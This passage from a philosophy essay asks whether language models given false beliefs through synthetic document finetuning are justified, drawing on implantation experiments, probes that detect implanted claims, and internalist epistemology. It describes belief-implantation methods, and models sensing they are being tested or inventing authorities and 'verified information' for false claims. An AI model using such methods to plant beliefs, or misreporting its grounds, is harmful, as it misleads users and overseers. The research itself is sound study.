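The second condition is harder to meet than it looks because the synthetic documents do more than state that Indonesia withdrew. They might also give the government's reasons or quote a minister, and for the twin's documents to be accurate, those details must be true too. In a collection of 40,000 documents, some will probably contradict each other on minor points, so there is no possible world in which every detail is true. "Accurate" therefore has to mean accurate about the withdrawal and its main circumstances.

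The origin of the twin's documents matters too. If the twin's developer had also invented them and Indonesia had withdrawn by coincidence, the twin's belief would be true by luck, like the belief of someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock. For the twin to be in Norma's position, people who knew about the withdrawal must have written the reports. They would be extremely unlikely to write exactly the texts that a language model invented in our world, but that is no stranger than a supercomputer reproducing every detail of Norma's walk in the park.

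Under these conditions, the two models have the same weights, and the same question produces the same activations in both. Anything inside the twin that supports its belief is therefore also inside the deceived model. Provided that their words mean the same thing in both worlds, parity implies that if the twin is justified in believing that Indonesia withdrew, so is the deceived model.

The two models can easily stop being duplicates once they are in use, however. The supercomputer controls everything Vicki experiences, but the developer controlled only the training documents. If both models search the web for news about Indonesia and BRICS, they will get different results, and their activations will differ from then on even though their weights stay the same. Parity therefore applies only to what the models believe before they look anything up.

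### Claims that have no accurate twin

Some implanted claims are not true in any possible world. Slocum and colleagues, for example, implanted the claim that sums such as 2 + 2 have different answers in different places. No accurate documents could make that claim, so a model trained to believe it cannot have a duplicate trained on accurate documents.

Silins points out a similar limit for beliefs about one's own mind. If two people are in the same internal states and have the same beliefs about which states they are in, either both are right or both are wrong. Likewise, if a model makes a false claim about its own weights, such as how many it has, a duplicate making the same claim would also be wrong because its weights are the same. But a false claim about who trained the model concerns its history, so it could be true of a duplicate trained by another company.

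### The cake models

The model was fine-tuned on the claim that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F, with frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. This claim could have been true, but an accurate twin for this model is an odd case. The model's original training data contains the usual advice to bake at 350°F, and the twin's must too, since the twin has to start from the same weights. So in the twin's world professional bakers do recommend 450°F, but the original training data is wrong about cakes and the fine-tuning documents correct it.

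Parity still applies to this pair, but it is less useful. It shows only that the two models are either both justified or both unjustified, and the argument against reliabilism also needs the undeceived believer to be justified. That is easy to accept in the BRICS case, because nothing in the twin's earlier training contradicted the news it learned. The cake twin had to accept one set of documents over everything it had previously learned about baking, so although its new belief was true, it isn't obvious that the twin was justified in adopting it.

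In any case, someone who asks whether the cake model is as justified as a model trained on the truth probably isn't thinking of this twin. They are more likely to mean a second model in our own world, which the developer trains on documents recommending 350°F, butter at room temperature and a teaspoon or two of vanilla. She uses the same starting weights, procedure and seed, and the same number of documents:

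W₁ = T(W₀, D₁, s)

W₂ = T(W₀, D₂, s)

These are *matched models*, meaning that the same procedure produced both, but from documents that assert different claims. Because D₁ and D₂ differ, the weights differ too.

The difference in weights can be small. Slocum and colleagues used a method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns an addition to them. They also tried restricting the addition to each table of weights so that every row was a multiple of a single row. With this restriction, one pass through the documents worked much less well than usual, but ten passes implanted the claims strongly. So two models could share their original weights, differ only by these simple additions, and still give opposite advice about the oven.

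The cake models also differ in how well their new beliefs fit with their old ones. The false documents contradict what the model already knew, and some of that knowledge survives training, as the reasoning model's remark about 350°F showed. The accurate documents create no such conflict because they match what the model already knew.

For the same reason, equal numbers of documents need not produce equally firm beliefs. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 documents were enough to implant the more plausible claims, as measured by direct questions, but the egregious ones took hold better with more documents. The researchers also repeated a smaller set of documents while keeping the total amount of training the same. The plausible claims took hold about as well with 2,000 distinct documents as with 40,000. But for one egregious claim, about programmers skipping any code below an "ignore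 below" comment, the rate of false answers fell from 80 to 50 per cent.

### A parity claim for matched models

Matched models believe different things, so at most we can claim that their different beliefs are equally well supported. If the documents and the starting weights together support each model's belief equally well, then the two models are equally justified, even if only one belief is true.

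The intuition about Vicki does not establish this by itself. Even mentalism has no consequences for believers whose internal states differ, so a mentalist could agree that Vicki is as justified as Norma and still think the September bridge model is worse off than the May one. Silins also objects that mentalism only compares believers and doesn't explain what justifies a belief. Comparing matched models requires such an explanation, specifically some account of how well a set of documents supports a claim.

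But the intuition can support the claim indirectly. The September bridge model could have an internal duplicate in a world where the bridge did reopen in September and the reports are genuine. The intuition implies that the September model is as justified as this twin. Like the May model in our world, the twin learned the correct date from accurate reports. The two sets of reports were equally numerous, detailed and consistent, and nothing in either model's earlier training favoured one month over the other, so it is hard to see why either would be better justified. If the twin and the May model are equally justified, then the September model is as justified as the May model.

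Only the first comparison relies on the demon intuition, and a reliabilist who rejects parity will reject that comparison. The second is an ordinary judgement about how well two sets of accurate reports support what they assert.

The second comparison fails for the cake models. The 450°F model is still as justified as its twin in the world where bakers recommend 450°F. But that twin's documents conflict with its earlier training, while the 350°F model's documents agree with its own, so the two beliefs don't have equal support. Someone who fully accepts parity can therefore still hold that the 450°F model is less justified than the 350°F model. The difference in support doesn't depend on the false documents being false, since it would remain if the bakers had changed their minds and the recipes were out of date.

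Parity, in Littlejohn's formulation, requires only that both counterparts are justified or neither is, not that their reasons are equally good. Suppose Audrey and Cooper both conclude that their kettles will soon boil. Audrey knows that her stove is lit, and on some theories whatever a person knows is part of her evidence. Cooper's stove is not lit, so if a falsehood cannot be evidence, he lacks this evidence. Both might be justified in their conclusions even though Audrey's reasons are better.

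If this is right, the argument about the bridge models shows only that the September model is justified if the May model is. To show that their beliefs are equally well supported, we would also have to assume that internal duplicates have the same evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman accept that assumption, while Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what she knows, a view that rules the assumption out.

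A test of matched models would also need a way to check that the starting weights don't favour one claim. Slocum and colleagues measured something close to this by giving the original model a true and a false answer to choose between and recording how much probability it put on the false one. On most of their measures, that probability accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in how well the false claims took hold. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor. A researcher could use the probabilities to pick two claims that the original model finds about equally likely, such as two dates for the bridge.

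This would help make the comparison fair, but the measure predicts how readily a model will come to believe a claim, not how good its reasons are. A developer might use enough extra documents to make the 450°F model as confident as the 350°F model. If those documents only repeat the earlier ones' claims, it is doubtful that they give the model any more reason for its belief. Someone who hears a rumour from fifty people who all got it from the same source has little more reason to believe it than someone who hears it from one of them.

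### Why a failed probe does not show that two models are identical

For the most plausible claims, Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probes could not distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. This result does not show that a model with a plausible false belief is an internal duplicate of a model with a true one.

If two models are duplicates, their corresponding activations are equal whenever they process the same text, so no test of their internals could tell them apart. The failed probes show much less, because the researchers looked only for a weighted sum of one layer's activations that would separate true from false.

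A more complicated calculation could separate true statements from false ones even when a weighted sum can't. Suppose two of the activations, *x* and *y*, are both 1 or both −1 when a statement is true, but one is 1 and the other −1 when it is false. No weighted sum of *x* and *y* separates the true statements from the false ones, because no straight line has the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on one side and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on the other. But the product of *x* and *y* is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

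The probes also compared different statements within one model, so they could not have shown that two models are the same. The model must represent a statement about Syria differently from one about golf, or it could not answer questions about either. The probes tested only whether the false statements shared something that the true ones lacked.

Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues shows how much a fine-tuned model can differ from the original in places that a truth probe would not measure. They ran a small Qwen model on 2,000 samples of ordinary web text, before and after implanting a claim, and averaged the difference in its activations. When they translated this average into words, many of the words concerned the implanted claim, although the web text did not. Adding more of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling the synthetic documents.

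The experiment used a basic form of SDF, and mixing ordinary web pages into the training data weakened the effect. It also compared each fine-tuned model with the original rather than with a model trained on matched documents. Two models trained on documents about baking would probably have shifted in much the same way, even if the documents gave different temperatures. Still, implanting a claim can change a model's activations on unrelated text, and a probe for truth is not designed to detect this.

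The failed probes are more relevant to whether matched models have equally good support. If the September model's activations marked its date as doubtful and the May model's did not mark its own, that would be a reason to deny that the two beliefs are equally well supported. The probes found no such mark for claims about events after the knowledge cutoff.

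## What internalism says about the deceived model

Littlejohn's version of parity leaves open whether two internal duplicates have equally good support for their beliefs. Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, argue for a stronger version. They think internalism is best understood as mentalism, the claim that the justification of a person's beliefs *supervenes* on the person's mental states, including stored ones such as memories not currently in mind. This means that the justification cannot differ unless the mental states do, as the total on a bill cannot differ unless some price or quantity does. The claim covers all possible worlds, so it applies to Norma and Vicki.

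Let M(x) be all of a believer's mental states, and J(x) the degree to which each of the believer's beliefs is justified. For any two possible believers x and y,

if M(x) = M(y), then J(x) = J(y)

Duplicates are therefore justified to the same extent, which is more than Littlejohn's parity requires.

Feldman and Conee support the claim with pairs of cases. In one pair, Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned hotel lobby and believe the day is very warm because yesterday's newspaper forecast it. Bob then steps outside and feels the heat, which makes his belief better justified than Ray's. The heat was there all along, but it changed Bob's justification only once it affected his mind. Feldman and Conee find the same pattern in their other cases, though they grant this doesn't prove there are no exceptions.

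Another of Feldman and Conee's cases involves something very like an implanted belief. Hilary is a brain in a vat whose captors recently took him from an ordinary life. He believes that he ate oatmeal for breakfast yesterday, but the captors induced the memory. In the first version, the memory is faint, and Hilary finds oatmeal distasteful and has no idea why he would have eaten it. In the second, the memory is vivid and the breakfast is typical for him. The belief is false and has an abnormal source in both versions, but Feldman and Conee judge it well justified only in the second, because Hilary has better evidence there.

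### The verdict on strict duplicates

For the BRICS model and its accurate twin, the argument from mentalism goes as follows:

1. The two models have the same weights, and the same question produces the same activations in both.
2. A model's weights and activations settle what mental states it has, if it has any.
3. So the two models are exactly alike mentally.
4. By mentalism, each is justified in believing that Indonesia withdrew to the same extent as the other.

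Nothing in the argument depends on whether the documents were accurate.

The second step is the easiest to doubt, because many philosophers think that what a mental state is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. Silins mentions a view on which people experience a colour only if their experiences reliably track it. Someone could similarly hold that a state of a network represents Indonesia's dealings with BRICS only if it reliably tracks them. The two models might then differ mentally despite having identical weights, and mentalism would not imply that they are equally justified. This is less of a worry in the BRICS case than it might be elsewhere, because the two worlds have the same history until January 2025, so both models learned the words "Indonesia" and "BRICS" from the same texts about the same things. A philosopher might also accept that surroundings help determine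 mental states and still be an internalist about justification. Bartholain (2023), in *Externalist Internalism*, examines whether that combination is consistent.

Like parity in general, this equality does not show that either model is justified. It also doesn't settle anything about matched models, because their mental states differ. To settle either matter, we need an account of what could support a model's belief.

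### Which of a model's states could be evidence

Feldman and Conee favor a form of mentalism called *evidentialism*, which holds that justification depends entirely on the believer's evidence. The bridge models no longer have the reports they learned from, so any evidence has to come from something they have now. The candidates are dispositions stored in the weights, activations during an answer, text in the context window, and reasoning the model writes before it answers. The comparison between matched models depends on which of these count as evidence.

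Suppose a model's stored dispositions can count as evidence. The disposition to give September as the date is the belief itself, so it can't also be evidence for that belief. But the September model also learned that the repairs overran and that the town relied on a ferry all summer, and these stored beliefs support its date. The May model might have similar support from reports of a June market on the bridge. The two bridge models would then be equally justified, but the cake models would not, because whatever the 450°F model retains of the usual advice is evidence against its new belief.

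Not everything a model could produce on request is stored evidence. Feldman and Conee discuss an example of Alvin Goldman's in which a train passenger has woken from a nap but not yet opened his eyes. He could easily get evidence about the landscape by looking, but he doesn't have it yet. Similarly, a model that could search the web for the bridge's reopening date doesn't yet have the evidence it would find. Invented support has an even weaker claim to be stored evidence. When one of Sutradhar and Roger's models relied on a false claim from its prompt, it made up an authority for the claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. If the model composed the authority on the spot, it was not drawing on evidence it already had.

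Some internalists hold that only conscious states can justify a belief. Feldman and Conee think this is defensible, and suggest that a person who has forgotten where she learned something may still be justified by the vividness of the recollection and her feeling of confidence. Models may have no conscious states, but the nearest equivalent view would count only what is active while the model answers. Both bridge models give their dates confidently, so on this view they are again equally justified. But the cake models may be equally justified too, which is a problem for the view. If someone asks for an oven temperature and the usual advice doesn't affect the 450°F model's activations, that model has no active evidence against its answer. And since repetition alone can raise a model's confidence, confidence by itself seems to be weak justification.

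If the context window contains only a question about the bridge, its text doesn't affect whether the two bridge models are equally justified. If that text were their only evidence, neither model would have any support for its date. If the user pastes in a news report saying that the bridge reopened in May, both models get the same new evidence, but it supports one model's belief and counts against the other's, so they are no longer equally justified.

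Text in the context window is less clearly part of a model's mind, since it might be more like a notebook that a person consults. According to a symposium abstract published by the Collège de France (2012), Feldman and Conee's supervenience claim is compatible with the "extended mind" hypothesis, on which things outside the head can be part of a person's mental states. A mentalist who rejects that hypothesis can still count the activations that the text produces as mental, so whether the text itself counts rarely affects the verdict.

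Adding text can also lead a model to draw on knowledge that contradicts the text. Slocum and colleagues took models with an implanted belief and restated the claim in the system prompt. This slightly strengthened belief in some of the more plausible claims but substantially weakened belief in the egregious ones. Perhaps having an absurd claim in the prompt led the models to compare it with their other knowledge.

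Written reasoning becomes part of the context window as the model produces it, but it need not reflect what produced the model's answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from John Greco, in which a traveller named Charlie believes that he will arrive on time. He remembers the timetable and knows which stations he has passed, but he believes it out of wishful thinking and would do so without this evidence. Charlie has good reasons for his belief, but doesn't believe it *for* those reasons. Slocum and colleagues' models rarely switched positions while reasoning, which is at least consistent with their answers having been fixed in advance.

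Even idle reasoning can reveal evidence that a model has. The reasoning model that mentioned the common advice to bake at 350°F had stated evidence against its own belief in 450°F. It was justified in keeping that belief only if it had a good reason to set the advice aside.

### Retained knowledge as a defeater

SDF adds a claim to a model that already has many beliefs, some of which may be defeaters. Because these beliefs come from the original training, they affect the deceived model and its accurate twin alike. They matter to whether either model is justified and to how matched models compare.

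Claims about events after the knowledge cutoff conflict least with a model's original training. Nothing in the BRICS model's original training reported what Indonesia did in January 2025, so the model has no contrary memory. It resembles the Hilary who vividly remembers a typical breakfast. But it may have beliefs about its own limits. When Slocum and colleagues asked open-ended questions about such events, the original model declined to answer about half the time, on the grounds that they came after its cutoff. The fine-tuned models did so about a fifth of the time. A model that believes its information stops in 2023 has some reason to wonder how it could know about 2025. This casts doubt on the model's source, though it doesn't suggest that Indonesia stayed in the queue to join BRICS. The doubt would be misplaced, since fine-tuning did give the model later documents, but a misleading reason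 for doubt can still be a defeater.

Implanted claims about events before the cutoff contradict something the model once learned, such as the defeat of the Kansas amendment. If SDF overwrote that knowledge, it may no longer act as a defeater for the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues' standard probes classified the true version of most such claims as false, which suggests that the old beliefs no longer worked as defeaters. But related knowledge may survive, such as the fact that commentators later cited the Kansas vote as a sign that voters opposed abortion bans.

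The subtle claims are harder to assess because the conflict is spread over many beliefs. A model trained to believe that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane may know enough chemistry to work out that this is wrong, but never have done so. In a note, Feldman and Conee consider a person in a similar position, whose stored beliefs jointly imply that a conscious belief is false but are too complex to consider all at once. They list several answers open to an internalist. One is to count only the evidence the person is currently using, which leaves the belief undefeated. Another is to count all stored beliefs, which means the belief is defeated. A third is to count stored beliefs only if the person has noticed, or could readily notice, that they conflict with the belief.

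The last answer seems the most reasonable for people, who can't be expected to trace every consequence of what they know. Slocum and colleagues' tests give some indication of what it implies for models. SDF models usually failed to find the error in text stating a subtle claim, even when asked to look for one, so they could not readily notice the conflict. In the debates with Claude, however, Claude pointed out the contradictions, which put the conflict in the context window. A model that then ignored a good objection would have lost its justification, however firmly it kept the belief.

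A model trained on an egregiously false claim usually also has knowledge that defeats it. The gravity model still had the contrary knowledge, since the right question was enough to elicit it. If stored states count toward justification, the model was unjustified in believing the inverse cube law even while it was using the law to solve physics problems. If only active states count, whether the model is justified changes from one question to the next, which is a reason to count stored states too. We wouldn't say that a physicist is justified in using a law she knows to be false as long as she isn't thinking about its being false.

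Slocum and colleagues' reasoning experiments support the same conclusion. On the few occasions when a model switched between the true and false versions partway through its reasoning, it usually went from false to true on egregious claims and the other way on more plausible ones. What the model retained from its original training seems to have had some influence on its reasoning about egregious claims, but little on its reasoning about plausible ones.

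### What a model can access

Accessibilists need a separate argument to show that duplicates are equally justified. On Silins's formulation, accessibilism says that two people have justification to believe the same things if they can justifiably believe the same things through introspection and reasoning alone. He points out that Norma can arguably tell by introspection that she *sees* a duck, but an externalist may deny that Vicki has introspective justification for believing that she sees one. If the externalist is right, the two differ in what they can access, so accessibilism does not imply that their beliefs about the park are equally justified.

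If access means the ability to report something or use it in reasoning, the BRICS model and its twin have access to the same things. What a model can report or use depends only on its weights and the text in front of it, and these are the same for both. The two are therefore equally justified. An accessibilist could reject this definition and say that the twin has access to the *fact* that it learned from genuine reports. But this supposed access wouldn't let the twin do anything the deceived model can't, since both would give the same account of where they learned the claim.

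Some of a model's states are accessible in this functional sense and others are not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, introduced the Jacobian lens that Sutradhar and Roger later used. For each layer of a network, the lens relies on the average

J = E[∂h′ / ∂h]

where h is the activation at that layer and h′ is the activation at the final layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h would affect h′, and the average runs over positions in a thousand sample texts. Averaging separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from what it happens to make the model say in one text.

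The experimenters found that a fairly small set of representations, readable with the lens, were available for both report and reasoning. When they suppressed these representations, models could still write fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning. Something can be accessible without appearing in the output. In some safety tests, for instance, the lens picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model had not written that it suspected a test. The lens misses some accessible content because, in its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

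Mentalists and accessibilists can disagree about a model that has a state that counts against its belief but that it cannot report or use. One candidate is the activation pattern that let the adversarial probes detect most implanted falsehoods. If the model can neither report this pattern nor use it, an accessibilist can't treat it as a defeater. A mentalist might, but only if the pattern is a mental state with the right content. A pattern that reflects how often the training documents used words like "surprising" may represent a text as unusual without representing the claim as false.

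Replying to an example of Ernest Sosa's, Feldman and Conee argue that a person looking at a white figure with 23 sides isn't justified in believing that it has 23 sides just because it appears that way in her visual field. She needs either to recognise it as 23-sided or to know how 23-sided figures look. Similarly, a signature that goes with falsehood isn't evidence of falsehood for a model that doesn't recognise the connection. Most mentalists could therefore agree with accessibilists about the signatures that the probes found.

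The two views would still disagree if the signature really represented the claim as fabricated. But it is hard to see what would give a state that meaning if it didn't affect what the model said or did. The views are more likely to disagree about states that the model uses in a limited way, such as one that makes its answers slightly less confident but that it can't report or reason from. Bartholain's version of accessibilism uses a permissive notion of "ready access", and the more permissive the notion, the fewer such cases there will be.

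An inaccessible signature might also become accessible. Slocum and colleagues worry that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF could learn to infer from such a signature that a claim was false. The model would then be like a novice birdwatcher who has learned what woodpeckers look like and can now identify them by features she could already see.

### Telling a model that it was fine-tuned

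A developer could try to give the model a defeater by telling it what she has done. In another of Feldman and Conee's examples, Smith has excellent reasons to think that his colleague Jones owns a Ford and infers that someone in the office owns one. Jones is only pretending, but by coincidence another colleague does own a Ford. Once Smith has ample reason to believe that Jones is pretending, he is no longer justified in either belief, even though the second is true. Similarly, a credible warning about false training documents would undermine the accurate BRICS twin's justification as much as the deceived model's, although the warning would be mistaken in the twin's case.

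A warning that one of many beliefs is false, without saying which, gives a model little reason to doubt any one of them. If a model learns that one of its *n* beliefs is a false implant, and each is equally likely to be the one, the chance that any particular belief is the implant is 1/*n*. That is 0.01 per cent for 10,000 beliefs, but 10 per cent for ten beliefs about baking, which is enough to matter.

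Models are not good at working out by themselves which information a warning refers to. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. Those trained with the basic form of SDF sometimes named the right topic, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. They seem to have named the topic because training had made it prominent, not because they had detected anything wrong with it. Models trained with the full method hardly ever identified the topic, though they sometimes did when a second model questioned them over four turns.

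Knowing that SDF exists is an even weaker reason for doubt. The researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique before implanting false claims. They also put the post in the system prompt of models that already had implanted beliefs. Neither method reduced the false answers. Continuing to believe the claims is not obviously irrational, just as it is not irrational to keep believing a newspaper after learning that some newspapers print forgeries.

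The warning "You were just finetuned on something false" was more pointed because a question about the implanted claim immediately followed it, which gave the model some reason to suspect that claim in particular. The right response then depended on what other information the model had. A model that retains the usual advice about cakes can answer 350°F. The Kansas model may have had no such alternative, and the common sense and first principles it was told to use can't show how people voted. The reasonable response was to say that it wasn't sure. Instead, it replied that verified information showed the amendment had passed, which was more than it could support.

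A model that kept its belief after the warning was not necessarily irrational. Anyone can type the same warning to a model that was never trained on false documents, so a model has some reason to discount it. The scoring also discarded ambiguous answers, so the results could leave out cases where a model sensibly suspended judgement. But if a model has good reason to trust the warning, internalism implies that keeping the belief with undiminished confidence would be unjustified, both for the deceived model and for its twin.

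### Whether models can have reflective justification

These verdicts assume that models can meet internalist standards. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that they can't. Hila distinguishes reliably passing on information from *reflective* knowledge, which requires a person to understand why a claim is true or at least to evaluate the reliability of its source. According to Hila, language models can do the first, but they have no access to the reasons why their information is well founded. To have that access, they would need to represent to themselves the conditions under which they learned. When given inaccurate data, they reproduce the errors. If Hila is right, the deceived model and its twin are equally justified only in the sense that neither has any reflective justification.

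The objection relies partly on Hila's empirical claim that models cannot evaluate evidence, which looks too strong. The Jacobian lens showed a model flagging suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it, so models can apparently make some assessments of the text in front of them and use these in reasoning. The objection is more convincing about beliefs acquired in training. The fine-tuned models failed to identify what they had just learned, which suggests that they have little access to where such beliefs came from.

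The best reply is that internalism does not require so much. William Alston argued that the usual case for internalism would also require believers to be able to tell what justifies their beliefs, which few people could do. Feldman and Conee agree that this demand is implausible, but deny that internalists have to make it. On their view, having the right evidence can be enough. If the September model believes that the repairs overran until late August, that belief supports its date whether or not the model has a belief about what justifies what. The model may need to grasp that a bridge under repair is usually closed, but that is a belief about bridges, and models can report and apply beliefs of that kind.

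Hila's standard would also exclude much of what people believe. As Hila acknowledges, people have to take most of their knowledge on trust. Someone who read about the bridge last year and has forgotten where she read it can't explain much better than the model why her source was reliable. She can, however, draw on a lifetime of checking what she reads, and it is uncertain how far a model's general knowledge about news reports can substitute for that experience.

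The reply works best for mentalists, who don't require access. Accessibilists who require only that the evidence be available can accept it too. Those who also require access to the reasons why it is good evidence should probably side with Hila. Sutradhar and Roger's belief rate counts responses that cite the prompt as failures, and these were especially common for events after the knowledge cutoff. But an accessibilist would give the model credit for those responses, because it correctly identified its source.

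The table gives the verdicts on the assumption that models have beliefs and that Hila's stricter standard does not apply.

| Case | Mentalism, if stored states count | Mentalism, if only active states count | Accessibilism |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS model and accurate twin | Equally justified | Equally justified | Equally justified, if access is functional |
| May and September bridge models | Equally supported | Equally supported | Equally supported |
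| 350°F and 450°F cake models | 450°F model worse off | Equal unless the usual advice becomes active | 450°F model worse off if it can recall the usual advice |
| Claim about an event after the cutoff | No contrary evidence about the event | No contrary evidence about the event | No contrary evidence about the event |
| Claim about an event before the cutoff | Defeated if enough contrary knowledge survives | Defeated only while that knowledge is active | Defeated if the model can recall that knowledge |
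| Subtle claim | Depends on whether unnoticed conflicts count | Undefeated until the conflict becomes active | Undefeated unless the model could notice the conflict |
| Egregious claim | Usually defeated | Defeated only while contrary knowledge is active | Usually defeated |
| Signature the model cannot report or use | Defeater only if it represents the claim as false | The same, while it is active | Not a defeater |

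## Deceived or brainwashed

On these verdicts, the deceived model is in Vicki's position, with misleading evidence and beliefs that fit it. A less flattering comparison is with a brainwashed person. He also ends up with false beliefs through no fault of his own, but he has them because somebody implanted them, not because he responded to evidence.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Audi held in 1993 that the belief of a demon's victim has more in its favor than that of a brainwashed person. Suppose Vicki, the demon's victim, believes that there is a duck on the pond because she seems to see one, while a brainwashed man believes it because his captors drilled it into him. The obvious explanation for the difference is that Vicki has an experience that supports her belief and holds the belief because of it. Blame can't explain the difference, because neither of them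 is to blame, and reliability can't either, because both beliefs come from unreliable processes.

A model could therefore resemble the brainwashed man by having no support for its belief, or by having support that played no part in producing it. The September bridge model's stored details about the late repairs and the ferry give its belief some support. But the same documents implanted both the belief and those details, so we still need to ask whether training on documents is a way of responding to those documents.

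Some internalists would call that question irrelevant. Hilary's captors induced his memory of breakfast, but Feldman and Conee judge his belief well justified when the memory is vivid. On this view, if brainwashers supply vivid memories along with the conviction, their victim is as justified as Vicki, and Audi's contrast applies only to cruder methods. Anyone who thinks a belief's origin matters will want to know more about what training does.

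### The argument that training is not a response to evidence

A believer responds to evidence only if she changes her mind because of something that bears on whether a claim is true. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to involve this. The training rule changes the weights to make the documents easier to predict, and it would do the same with a novel or a parody. Training includes no step at which the model could reject a report as doubtful and keep its existing beliefs.

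The training rule makes its largest corrections to the words that the model found least likely, whereas a sensible reader who meets a very improbable claim will usually trust the writer less. Suppose the model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next. The usual measure of its error is −log *p*, and the rule then pushes up the score that determines that word's probability, with a push of size 1 − *p*. If the next word is "September", the push is 0.1 when the model gave it a 90 per cent chance and 0.99 when the model gave it a 1 per cent chance.

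The model doesn't keep the documents either. Someone who learned the date from a newspaper may remember reading it, and can reconsider if she hears that the paper has printed forgeries. The September model can't do this. *Language Models' Activations Linearly Encode Training-Order Recency* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) suggests that its weights may carry some trace of when it learned things, but that trace wouldn't identify the source.

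Another experiment makes the comparison with brainwashing more vivid. Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with invented conversations in which, for example, a user asks about baking and the assistant recommends 450°F. Training the model to predict both sides of the conversation implanted the false claims about as well as training on documents did. Yet nobody in these conversations tells the model anything, because the false claims appear in the lines of the assistant, the character the model plays. We would say that a person who came to believe something by rehearsing a script had been drilled. The comparison isn't perfect, because training on the assistant's lines alone worked less well.

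All this describes training as a series of small adjustments to weights, and at that level human learning doesn't look like a response to evidence either. When someone reads a newspaper, connections between her brain cells change, and we could describe any one of those changes without referring to reasons. A better test of whether training responds to evidence is whether the process as a whole is sensitive to features of the documents that bear on the truth.

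### Which features of the documents matter

Probability theory gives a standard for how a listener should respond to reports. The *odds* on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let *r* be how many times likelier a source is to make a report if the claim is true than if it is false. After *n* independent reports from such sources,

odds after = odds before × *r*ⁿ

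If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and *r* is 3, seven reports bring them to about 2 to 1. If *r* is 1, because the source would print the claim whether or not it was true, reports don't change the odds, however many there are. A listener who treats reports as evidence should therefore need more of them for an improbable claim, and should care who makes them. She should also be less convinced when the reports contradict each other.

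SDF meets part of this standard. Implausible claims need more documents, and agreement among the documents matters a great deal. Slocum and colleagues began with poor documents that sometimes contradicted the universe context, referred to it only vaguely and still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents to improve different features. Making them more consistent with the universe context or more direct in stating its contents strengthened the beliefs substantially. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

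A careful reader would also care about consistency. Directness would help in either case, since a clear statement makes both better testimony and more effective drilling. It is harder to see how anyone weighing the evidence could be so indifferent to realism. A reader who found "[Name Here]" where the mayor's name should be would suspect that no reporter had written the story.

The experiments on credibility suggest the same conclusion. Slocum and colleagues varied the sources in their finished documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and another removed all names and affiliations. These versions worked about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the beliefs on some measures, especially the test in which the model compares full descriptions of the true and false versions.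 But those descriptions are themselves highly technical, and the rewriting made the documents more generic, so this is weak evidence that the model deferred to experts.

These results do not show that models cannot weigh sources, because none of these versions attributed the claims to a source with a bad reputation. The number of documents may also have hidden an effect of the source. If a source is just 1 per cent likelier to make a report when it is true, 40,000 independent reports multiply the odds that it is true by a number with more than 170 digits. The reports were not independent, since they all came from one description, but the model was given no indication of this. Without that information, even a listener who weighed every source perfectly would end up certain, whether the sources were distinguished or obscure. A better test would use fewer documents, with good and bad sources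 contradicting each other.

Earlier work suggests that models can learn to treat sources differently. In *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) attached arbitrary character strings to texts during fine-tuning, with some strings marking useful texts and others not. In further fine-tuning, the model made more use of new texts that carried a string marking usefulness. Slocum and colleagues cite this result as a reason for their own credibility experiments, which came a year later and found no strong effect. The two findings are compatible because in the earlier experiment the model learned what the markers meant just before it was tested, whereas the later one relied on whatever the model had picked up about reputations in pretraining.

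The variety of the documents also matters, but mostly to how the model uses the claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. On direct questions, the paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents, even though paraphrasing a report adds no evidence. But models trained on varied documents did much better on tests of how widely they applied the claim, so they seem to have learned to reason with it rather than just recite it.

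The findings suggest that the model is like a gullible reader, who believes what she reads if it is consistent and repeated often enough. She responds to evidence, unlike the brainwashed man, but not as well as Vicki does. A defender of the model could say that people also believe most of what they read without checking, and that we count them as justified if nothing looks wrong. This is a fair defence of a model whose documents looked genuine, but not of one that learned from reports with the mayor's name missing.

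### From surgery to testimony

Mechanistic editing is the clearest case of surgery because the model, like the brainwashed man, never receives a report that it could respond to well or badly. Editing also often implants only one aspect or consequence of the claim, so the new belief, like his, gets little support from other beliefs.

Prompting is closest to testimony. The claim is in the model's context while it answers, so the model can identify its source, compare it with what it learned in training, and reject it. Prompted models often did reject the claim when challenged, like people who had gone along with a story without being convinced. Pasting the whole universe context into the system prompt supplied more information but worked less well than the best persuasive prompts.

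SDF falls between deception and brainwashing. The model processes reports, as a listener would, but they affect its later answers only by changing its weights. Sutradhar and Roger's method is also a mixture, since the claim stays in the prompt but the model has been trained to treat it as its own knowledge. The method resembles hypnotic suggestion more than ordinary testimony.

The depth of a belief does not show where it falls on the scale from deceived to brainwashed. SDF produces deeper beliefs than prompting does, but a brainwashed zealot can also defend his beliefs against every challenge. A web search often changed an SDF model's answers, which is better evidence and suggests the model was closer to deceived, since a zealot would have dismissed the results.

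### Sally and the forgotten source

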